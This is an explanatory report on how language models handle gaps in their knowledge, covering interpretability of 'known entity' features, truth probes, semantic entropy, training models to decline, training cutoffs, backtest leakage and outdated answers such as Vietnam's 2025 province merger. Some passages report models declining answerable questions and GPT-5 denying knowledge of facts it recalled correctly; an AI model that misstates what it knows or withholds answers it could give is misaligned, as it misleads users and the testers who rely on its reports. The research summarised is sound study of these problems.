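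These features affect whether the model answers. The chat version of the smaller Gemma model declined some of 100 questions about unknown names. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, it declined almost all of them, and it also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature instead, it invented facts about Wilson Brown. The strengthened signals were about twice the normal size of the whole representation, so these results don't show how much the features matter in ordinary use. When the researchers changed the weights so that the model could no longer use the "unknown" feature, refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence of the feature's normal role.

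The features came from the base model, which had only been through pretraining. A model therefore learns to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names before anybody trains it to say "I don't know". Post-training apparently connects this signal to refusals, but the connection is incomplete. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a particular film or player, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names.

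### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

In 2025, researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks a question. If the model recognises the subject, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball". Asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, it declines because the "can't answer" features stay active. When the researchers activated the "known entity" features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random, in one case chess.

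This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked for a paper by a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one. For Karpathy, some of the "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

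The circuit is only part of the explanation. For example, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, and the researchers needed unnaturally strong signals to change its answers. But the Karpathy case fits other evidence. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when a model answers wrongly because it knows nothing about a subject, its internal processing differs from that behind a correct answer. When it draws on real knowledge about the subject and still answers wrongly, the processing is very similar to that behind a correct answer. The internal signals therefore mainly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls answers the question.

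Users are therefore more likely to get a refusal when they ask about a person the model doesn't recognize than when they ask for an obscure detail about someone well known. The second kind of question may be more dangerous, because a false answer will fit what the reader already knows about the person.

### Reading truth from internal states

Other researchers have tried to detect directly whether a statement is true. They run a model on many true and false statements, record the representation h of the last token, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the results:

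p(true) = σ(w · h)

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights w define a "truth direction" in the model's representations.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One "unknown" feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in a chat version of Gemma reached 0.73 at predicting wrong answers before the model gave them. The same feature also responds to ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

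On simple statements like "The city of Paris is in France", probes score close to 1. According to *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a simple probe is enough because false statements mostly shift the average representation in one direction. The paper confirms this for models with up to 70 billion weights, but only on prepared statements, not on text that a model generates freely.

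Probes often fail on statements unlike those in their training data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements about which country a city is in and tested them on negated versions, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was about 0, meaning the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. They had probably learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, which makes the original statements true but the negated ones false. Probes on the middle layers handled negation well.

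Even those probes failed on statements that required counting, such as a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model did represent whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction in its activations from the one the first probe had learned.

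*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well everywhere. So a general truth signal exists, but researchers can find it reliably only if they already have examples of the errors they want to catch.

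The model may not use this signal at all. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's representations along the general truth direction, its preference for correct answers weakened slightly. Pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened that preference.

Some of what probes detect can also be measured from the model's output. A correct answer usually has a higher probability than a wrong one, so a probe can score well just by detecting the model's confidence in its output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for this confidence removed about 60% of the probe signal, on average, across 14 models. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong detector from the output alone, and adding the internal states raised its AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended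 questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Researchers often compare probes with much simpler output-based detectors, which makes the internal states look more useful than they are.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Detectors that use only the output are easier to apply, and some work without access to the weights. The one that takes the least computation uses the probability of the answer, which the model computes anyway. This probability is a product of token probabilities, so longer answers score lower, and researchers often use an average per token instead. Neither measure separates uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on the Boardwalk as the venue of Oasis's first gig but divide that probability among "the Boardwalk", "at the Boardwalk club" and "a Manchester venue called the Boardwalk".

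A user can also ask any chatbot how confident it is, for example as a percentage. But the model generates this figure as it generates any other text, and ordinary training does not ensure that the figure is well calibrated.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods of judging whether a claim is true, using three small open models. The claims came from nine collections, some written by people and others by models or simple programs. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the methods and, for comparison, for GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model.

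| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average uncertainty per token | 0.61 |
| Probability of the claim | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 0.72 |
| Best earlier probe | 0.72 |
| New probe combining the middle layers | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence after a web search | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1, without search | 0.84 |

Asking a model to judge a claim worked about as well as reading its internal states but took more computation. The models also declined to judge up to 58% of claims in languages other than English. Most probes of internal states beat even GPT-4.1 on the kind of claim they were trained on, but not on other kinds. Warnings matter most for the rarest subjects, but the probability a model assigned to a claim was least useful there.

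GPT-4.1 did much better than the small models, so current frontier models can probably judge claims better than most of these figures suggest. The test also differs from a chat, because most of the claims the models judged were not their own answers.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.73 would withhold many right answers along with the wrong ones. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the wrong answers would also withhold about 19% of the right ones, and one that catches 80% of the wrong answers would withhold about half of the right ones. With an AUROC of 0.84, these shares would fall to about 8% and 29%.

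### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A model that guesses tends to guess differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Software can therefore check for guessing by asking the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers vary. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested is about the smallest possible version of this method.

With more answers, the software needs to recognise when different wordings mean the same thing. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Nature* in 2024, which they called semantic entropy. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

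1. Generate several answers to the question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Have a language model compare the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
3. Divide the number of answers in each group by the total to get its share, p.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Imagine asking a model ten times where Oasis played their first gig. All ten answers have different wordings, but six of them mean the Boardwalk, three mean the Haçienda and one means King Tut's in Glasgow. The semantic entropy is

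H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits

If the software treated every wording as a separate answer, it would calculate log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the same as for ten random guesses. The next table compares this case with three others.

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the Boardwalk (right) | 0 bits |
| Six the Boardwalk, three the Haçienda, one King Tut's | 1.30 bits |
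| Ten different venues | 3.32 bits |
| All the Haçienda (wrong) | 0 bits |

If the system declines to answer whenever the entropy is above 1 bit, it will decline in the case of the ten random guesses. It will also decline in the mixed case, even though the most common answer is right. But it won't decline in the last case, because the model is as consistent there as in the first. The method is also slow, since it needs ten answers and many comparisons for one question.

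### Errors that a model repeats

Models are consistently wrong more often on some subjects than on others. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 older open models on multiple-choice questions and varied the prompt without changing the question, for instance by shuffling the options. They call it prompt multiplicity when such changes alter a model's answer.

Two versions of Llama 3 8B gave wrong answers to a question about a pregnant woman tested for Lyme disease. The base version chose different drugs depending on the order of the options, while the post-trained version chose tetracycline every time, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who asked the base version again with the options reordered might notice that something was wrong, but asking the post-trained version again would seem to confirm the wrong answer.

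Ganesh and colleagues measure the consistency of an answer as the probability that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same choice. They call the model consistent on a question if that probability is at least 0.8. With ten versions, about nine have to produce the same choice.

Models with similar accuracy can differ in how consistently they answer. On the medical test Med-HALT, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both got about 35% of the questions right, and this accuracy hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the options. But the Llama 2 model changed its answer at least once on about 61% of the questions, compared with only 31% for the Llama 3 model. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the Llama 3 model changed only 17% of its answers, although it got most of the questions wrong. A plausible explanation is that a misconception common on the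 web gives the model a clear but false answer to learn.

The researchers then tried four methods of detecting hallucinations, including token probabilities and a comparison of repeated answers. They calculated each model's average detection score for its right answers and for its wrong ones, and tested whether the two averages differed across the 16 models. On TruthfulQA, none of the methods showed a significant difference. All four did distinguish consistent answers from inconsistent ones.

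Ganesh and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that such methods detect consistency and not correctness. Across the three tests they report in most detail, 11 of 12 comparisons showed a significant difference for consistency, but so did 6 of 12 for correctness. They also acknowledge that comparing averages discards much of the information in the scores. Consistency is a useful sign of correctness when most errors are guesses, but a poor one when most errors come from something the model has learned wrongly.

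A model that learned a false claim from its training text, or a true one that has since become out of date, will repeat it with confidence no matter how many answers are sampled. Only better training data or an outside source can correct the error.

### Training a model to decline

Post-training can teach a model to act on its signals of uncertainty. TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method from 2025, uses the point values of the net score as rewards, so the model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

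RLCR, another method from 2025, has the model state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with its answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second penalises confidence that doesn't match the result. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Under RLCR, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its real chance of being right, p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore does best if it picks the answer most likely to be right and states its real chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27. Whoever uses the model can then choose a confidence threshold to suit the question, whereas with TruthRL the developer builds one threshold into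 the model.

Neither reward gives the model new information about what it knows. The model can only learn to make better use of signals like those described above, so it will probably still struggle with familiar names and consistent errors.

A developer can also train a model on examples of questions it should decline, but must first decide which questions those are. A common approach is to use the questions the model gets wrong. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, argue that this confuses missing facts with facts the model has trouble recalling. They worked with Pythia-12B, an older open model whose pretraining data anyone can search, and called a trivia question answerable if they found a document in those data that contained the answer. An earlier rule counted a question as unanswerable unless the model always got it right. They found such a document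 for 94.7% of the questions that rule counted as unanswerable.

The researchers then used 11,266 test questions, 594 of them unanswerable by their definition, to compare several ways of getting Pythia to decline. The table shows the outcomes for all the questions, calculated from the published precision and recall. In R-Tuning, the model learns to say, along with its answer, whether it is sure. RETAIN is the researchers' own method.

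| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" if unsure | 30% | 68% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on answers and "I don't know" | 38% | 59% | 3% |
| R-Tuning | 39% | 61% | <1% |
| RETAIN | 52% | 31% | 17% |

The ordinary training methods hardly made Pythia more cautious, probably in part because fewer than 5% of the training questions were unanswerable, so the model nearly always did better by answering. Pythia also seems to have had little basis for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, since it assigned almost the same probabilities to its answers to both. Gekhman and colleagues had much more success with a training set in which the answer to half of the questions was "I don't know".

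RETAIN instead searches the pretraining data for documents related to the question, and a fine-tuned copy of Pythia judges whether each of the top ten contains the answer. If none does, the system declines. Otherwise, another copy answers with the document in its context window. This halved the share of wrong answers and raised the share of correct ones, but much of the improvement comes from putting the answer in the model's context window. RETAIN is therefore closer to a search tool than to a model that detects gaps in its own knowledge. It also declined at least 1,300 questions that were answerable from the data, more than twice the number of unanswerable questions in the test.

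Defining a model's ignorance by what is in its training data is useful for research, but whether the model can answer matters more to a user. If a fact appeared once in the pretraining data and the model can't retrieve it, "I don't know" is still the right reply, unless more thinking or a search would recover it.

Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon guess unusually rarely for current commercial models, but their test scores can't show how Google achieved this. The scores also can't show how often the models decline questions they would have answered correctly, because an "I don't know" leaves no answer to grade.

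A tester can estimate how many correct answers a model withholds by asking the same questions again and telling it to guess. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about 33% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 9 percentage points when the prompt told it to guess. If its other answers stayed the same, declining had prevented nearly three wrong answers for every correct one it withheld.

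## Where a model's knowledge ends in time

A developer trains a language model on text collected up to some date, called the training cutoff, and tests the model before release. The weights then stay fixed. Zucchet and colleagues found that brief further training on newer text can erase old knowledge. Most users therefore get newer knowledge only with the next model. Developers usually report the cutoff as a single date, but for a particular subject that date can be wrong by months or years.

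### Reported cutoffs

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026 for that model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026 for the earlier model. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and LLM Reference, a third-party site, dates the model's announcement to 3 September. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, published in September 2026, lists a cutoff of March 2026 for that smaller model.

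| Model | Reported cutoff | Release, announcement or model card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2–3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5–7 months |

The gap is a range where a source gives only the month.

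A model's data keep ageing after release. Anthropic plans to keep Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027, when its data will be about 14 months old. A newer model does not always have newer data. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Cheaper models can have older data. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic's cheapest current model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a cutoff of February 2025, 16 months before Fable 5.1's. By October, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed June 2026 for all four models in its line-up.

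### Why one date is not enough

Anthropic defines its "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", which can be earlier than the end of the training data. Haiku 4.5 has a reliable cutoff of February 2025, but its training data runs to July 2025, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026.

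A model's knowledge of the last few months before its cutoff is likely to be thin because text about an event keeps accumulating for years. An election produces news reports within hours, but the analyses, court cases, encyclopedia articles and passing mentions come later. A dataset that ends a month after the election contains only the early reports. Models generally learn a fact only when it appears many times and in different wordings, so a model trained on this dataset will probably recall the election less well than an election two years earlier.

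Later training can also add newer material on only some subjects. Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3.8 Flash a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that its knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Google probably updated an older model with recent text on selected subjects, so the reported cutoff would be 14 months too late for the others.

A reported cutoff may also be too early. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that the date may cover only the pretraining data. The user preferences that developers collect for post-training can be more recent and may reveal a little about later events.

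### Measuring the cutoff with old versions of Wikipedia

The term "effective cutoff" comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. They define it separately for each resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that most closely matches the model. To find that version, they took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well a model predicted the first 512 tokens of each version, using perplexity:

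perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. A model usually has a lower perplexity on text it has trained on, so the month whose text has the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff.

Three families of models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, had their lowest perplexity on text from March 2020. That date is correct, because the Pile's copy of Wikipedia is from that month, and the dataset's creators gave it three times the normal weight.

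Newer models matched much older text than their developers intended. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data came from versions earlier than 2023. Most of these were in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. New Common Crawl releases contain many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. Another model, FalconRW, had no pages from Wikipedia's own site in its training data, but it still matched Wikipedia from around January 2020, three years older than its latest web data.

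Developers try to remove duplicate pages, but their software often misses copies with small differences. In one dataset, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of a page that differed only in spacing. Removing duplicates can also make the problem worse. When Pythia's developers removed the extra copies of March 2020 Wikipedia from the Pile and trained again, the effective cutoff moved earlier. This comparison is the best evidence that the number of copies from each period determines which version a model matches.

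However, perplexity does not show the latest date a model's knowledge covers. RedPajama may have learned plenty about 2022 from its newer copy of Wikipedia, even though its predictions fit the wording of 2019 better. The researchers also rescaled each model's results to run from 0 to 1, so a small difference between months looks as large as a big one. The method does show that old text can outweigh new text in the same model, which helps explain the outdated answers discussed in the next section.

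### Measuring it with questions about the news

Most commercial models do not give outsiders the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead asks models about news events to find the date when their answers get worse.

The researchers grouped about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 by story and used a DeepSeek model to write about 8,400 candidate questions. They then selected by hand 1,713 questions whose answers nobody could have predicted, about seven per week. For example, a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel in December 2024 qualifies, but one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 does not.

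Each model had to answer briefly without speculating, or write "I don't know". The DeepSeek model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how closely it matched the reference answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human graders.

Finally, an algorithm called PELT divided each model's scores, ordered by date, into periods with different averages. In its usual form for this task, it chooses the breaks that minimise

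Σ (score − average for its period)² + β × number of breaks

The penalty β keeps the algorithm from treating every fluctuation as a break. Suppose ten consecutive scores are 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, and the squared differences from it add up to 8. With a break in the middle, the two halves average 1.8 and 0.2, and the sum falls to 1.6. The algorithm therefore adds the break if β is less than 6.4.

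The table compares the breaks with the cutoffs that developers reported and those the models gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
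| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

For most of these models, except the weaker ones, the last break is within a few months of the cutoff date the developer reports. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged only 0.72 out of 2 even before its break, compared with about 1.7 for Grok 4. The two Gemma models have the same reported cutoff, but the smaller one's scores fell four months earlier. A model that recalls news poorly may fail first on the last months of its training data, which are thinly covered, so its effective cutoff depends on its ability as well as its data.

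The earlier breaks are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main pretraining data may have ended in early 2023, and that Anthropic then added a limited amount of newer text. But 13 of the models they tested, from nine developers, have a break in February 2023. It seems unlikely that so many companies stopped collecting most of their data in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web data they all use may have changed.

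Refusals can also make the test place the boundary too early, because a model that has learned to decline questions about recent events scores the same as one with no knowledge of them. After its last break, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions. Pęzik and colleagues therefore report refusals separately.

### Whether a model knows its own boundary

Most models in the table gave a cutoff earlier than the measured one, and gpt-oss-120b's was two years earlier. A model can't learn its own cutoff from ordinary web text, because that text was written before the model existed. It may instead repeat the cutoff that older chatbots gave for themselves. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, the reported cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

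Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared models' knowledge with their own reports of it, fact by fact. Their 2,226 facts about the United States, from 1999 to 2026, include monthly economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. In one test, the model has to choose the correct value from a list, such as 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 or 3.4% for inflation in June 2023. In another, each value is listed twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with a statement that it is guessing.

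A model could answer many of these questions correctly by repeating the previous month's figure. The researchers therefore removed those cases and measured accuracy on the remaining 1,340 facts, giving each type of interest-rate decision equal weight. Random guessing would score about 27%.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
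| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 got many more facts right than it claimed to know, while the small Qwen model claimed to know most of the facts but scored little better than chance. The gap for GPT-5 is somewhat exaggerated, because it claimed to know 38% of all 2,226 facts, but its 76% score covers only the harder 1,340. The published figures imply that it claimed to know about 45% of those 1,340.

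The test also makes a model's denials of knowledge look less accurate than they are, because picking Intel's closing price from four options is easier than recalling it. A model could reasonably answer that it doesn't know the price even if one option is vaguely familiar. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of the share prices but picked the right one 59% of the time. Still, its denials were a poor guide to what it had stored. Among the facts it said it did not know, it answered correctly on 75% of those from before its measured boundary and 33% of later ones.

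GPT-5's accuracy and its claims of knowledge both fell after the third quarter of 2024, in line with its reported cutoff of September 2024. For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on these facts dropped to chance after mid-2021, but the claims continued until early 2023. Its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023, and Pęzik and colleagues found the last break in its knowledge of the news in September 2023. A model's knowledge can therefore end more than two years earlier on one subject than on another.

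### Leakage in backtests

Researchers can test how well a model forecasts by asking it about future events and waiting for the outcomes, which may take months or years. Many prefer a backtest, in which the model predicts past events as if they had not happened yet. A backtest works only if the outcomes weren't in the model's training data. Otherwise the model can recall an answer, which will count as a successful forecast.

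Paleka and colleagues describe a possible leak in GPT-4o, which had a reported cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers added an instruction giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco. The meeting was not officially announced until 8 November, but the researchers caution that newspapers were already discussing a visit in October, so the model could have guessed the date.

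An experiment by Qian and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They told models to assume that it was the end of the month before each outcome. GPT-5's claims to know the answer in advance then fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, from 76% to 75%. It picked Intel's share price for January 2021, correct to the cent, from four options while denying that it knew the price. It labelled 99% of its answers about facts from before its boundary as predictions, and 82% of those were right, compared with 39% of its answers about later facts. A backtest limited to the earlier period would therefore have made GPT-5 look about twice as good at forecasting as it was.

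The safest remedy is to test a model only on events that happened after its release. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a few months between the reported cutoff and the first test question, but recent models are released so soon after their cutoffs that this gap can extend past the release date. Fable 5.1, for example, was released less than three months after its cutoff at the end of June. Using only events after release leaves fewer outcomes to test, which makes it hard to tell skill from luck.

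A forecasting test can leak answers even to a model with no knowledge of the outcomes. Suppose a question written in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a tester uses the question in 2025 because the answer is already known, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way. Search tools can also leak later information. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October.

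### Making a model answer from an earlier date

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions that they could answer differently with and without later knowledge. A simple instruction to ignore everything after a given date worked for GPT-4o on 65% of questions about events, but on only 51% of questions where later events mattered indirectly. In a failure of the second kind, a model told to answer as of mid-2019 might predict that the Tokyo Olympics would not take place in 2020, without mentioning the pandemic.

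The success rates rose to 74% and 66% when the model first had to restate its cutoff in a sentence and then briefly list relevant facts with their dates. Telling it instead to think step by step lowered the rate on the indirect questions to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought later events into the context window.

The researchers also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether 900 historical events had occurred, with the pretended cutoff set between zero and nine years before each event. The simple instruction worked 72% of the time and the longer one 90%. But the right answer under the cutoff was always "no", so any prompt that made the model say "no" more often would have raised the score. A model can also say "no" while its other answers still depend on what it knows, as GPT-5's predictions did. Better prompts may make a model act more consistently as if it had an earlier cutoff, but they don't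 remove the later facts from its weights.

The alternative is to train a point-in-time model, which uses only text from before a chosen date. If the dates on the text are right, the model can't leak later information, but every new date requires another training run. Qian and colleagues tested three families of such models, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, with cutoffs between 2014 and 2022 and at most about 1.5 billion weights. The models scored between 25% and 30%, close to chance, on facts from both before and after their cutoffs. The test found no sign of leakage, but the models did so poorly on earlier facts that they can't yet replace a large model in a backtest.

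## How models answer when the facts have changed since training

Josh Shapiro succeeded Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, answered Wolf when asked who governed the state in 2024. The paper puts the model's training cutoff at September 2022, so it could not have learned of the handover. But models also give outdated answers about changes covered by their training data, and sometimes about changes they describe correctly when the question is worded differently.

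### Three reasons for the same wrong name

Llama 2's case is the simplest because the change came after its training cutoff, so rewording the question will produce the right name only by luck. A reliable answer requires newer text, either from a search or in a successor model's training data.

If a model's training data end in March 2023, they contain eight years of articles that call Wolf the governor and about two months of articles that call Shapiro the governor, plus copies of old pages on other websites. The model may never learn the link to Shapiro well enough to recall it, even if the question includes a date.

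A third model's training data runs to 2025 and includes plenty of text about Shapiro. The model names him when asked who was governor as of 2024, but still answers "Wolf" to a plain "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" The boundary with the previous case is not sharp, since the older name has the advantage in both, but here a date in the question is enough to overcome it.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for conflicts of this last kind among 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, from heads of state to head coaches. They compared the probabilities that four small pretrained models gave to the old and new names. The models gave the old name a higher probability in 53 to 54% of cases, barely above chance, so they had probably learned little about many of these posts. The researchers therefore kept only the changes for which a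 model gave the new name a fairly high probability when the question included a date, which left 28 to 66% of the total. In 4 to 10% of these, the model gave the old name a higher probability without the date and the new name a higher probability with it. For heads of state, the share was 7 to 24%.

Putting a date in front of the plain question restored the new name in 61 to 81% of these conflicts. The selection method partly explains this high rate, because the researchers had picked the conflicts by checking that a dated question reversed the preference. An instruction to give the most up-to-date fact restored the new name in only 15 to 42%, which is a more informative result. Old articles also describe the governor of their time as current, which may be why a year works better than a request for the latest name.

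Hossain and colleagues suspect that models favor older facts because those facts appear more often in the training data, but they tested this only indirectly. They also compared probabilities rather than written answers, because their models often failed to answer in a usable form.

### Vietnam's new map

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged 52 of its 63 provinces into 23, leaving 34 in all. It also abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. The reform works well as a natural experiment because one widely reported event changed thousands of facts on a known day. Official tables list the correct answers before and after, and places the reform did not change serve as controls.

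Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, turned these tables into 7,995 questions in Vietnamese and tested 67 models on smaller sets of questions. The main test is to name the province an old ward or commune is in. For example, Hòa Hiệp commune was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province and is now in Ho Chi Minh City. The basic set has 80 places whose province was merged into one with a different name and 40 whose province kept its name.

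The researchers counted a model as having information about the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of the 80 places when the question began "after the 2025 reorganisation". Twenty models passed, but only one of them, Muse-Glimmer-30B, was among the 26 that the researchers ran themselves rather than through an online service. Three other models returned too many empty answers to be assessed, so the true number that would pass may be higher.

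Without the opening phrase, 14 of these 20 models gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the places. The other six ranged from 24% for GPT-6-Luna to 55% for Muse-Glimmer. Most wrong answers named only the old province, without mentioning the change, but 70% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers gave the old province and then mentioned the change.

Including a date in the question was usually enough to get the new province. When the question began with "as of" and a recent date, more than a year after the reform, six of the 20 models gave the new province every time. Eight did so when the question opened by naming the reform instead. The two openings worked about equally well for most models, but some of the weaker ones needed the reform to be named. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 20% right with the date and 78% with the reform.

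Naming the reform also helps a model guess. MiniMax-M3, which did not pass the knowledge test, rose from 0 to 43% when the question named the reform, but stayed at 8% or below when the question gave a date. It may have inferred from the reform that the province had merged, then picked a plausible neighbour. A date gives no such clue, so a question with a date is the better test of what a model has stored.

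A plain question therefore understates what a model knows. On plain questions alone, most of these 20 models would seem to have missed the reform, but they had learned about it and still answered from the older map. Questions that name the reform overstate how well a model will do in everyday use, because someone who types in an old address is unlikely to mention the reform.

The wording of the plain question may also prompt the old answer, because it names an abolished district and often the old province. Removing the province from the question made no difference to most models, and 19 of the 20 then gave only the new province in at most 11% of cases. But when Phan and Nguyen used only the new name of a ward, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first in 85 to 93% of their answers. These two models seem to interpret an old address as a question about the provinces before the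 reform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the new names that had also existed before the reform, so the wording can't explain its answers.

Thinking, which helps models recall many other facts, did not solve the problem. It lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on the plain questions from 51% to 9%, although another 42% of its answers then named both provinces, the old one first. Adding a date to the question also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to wrongly assign some unaffected places to a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on unaffected places fell by about 20 points.

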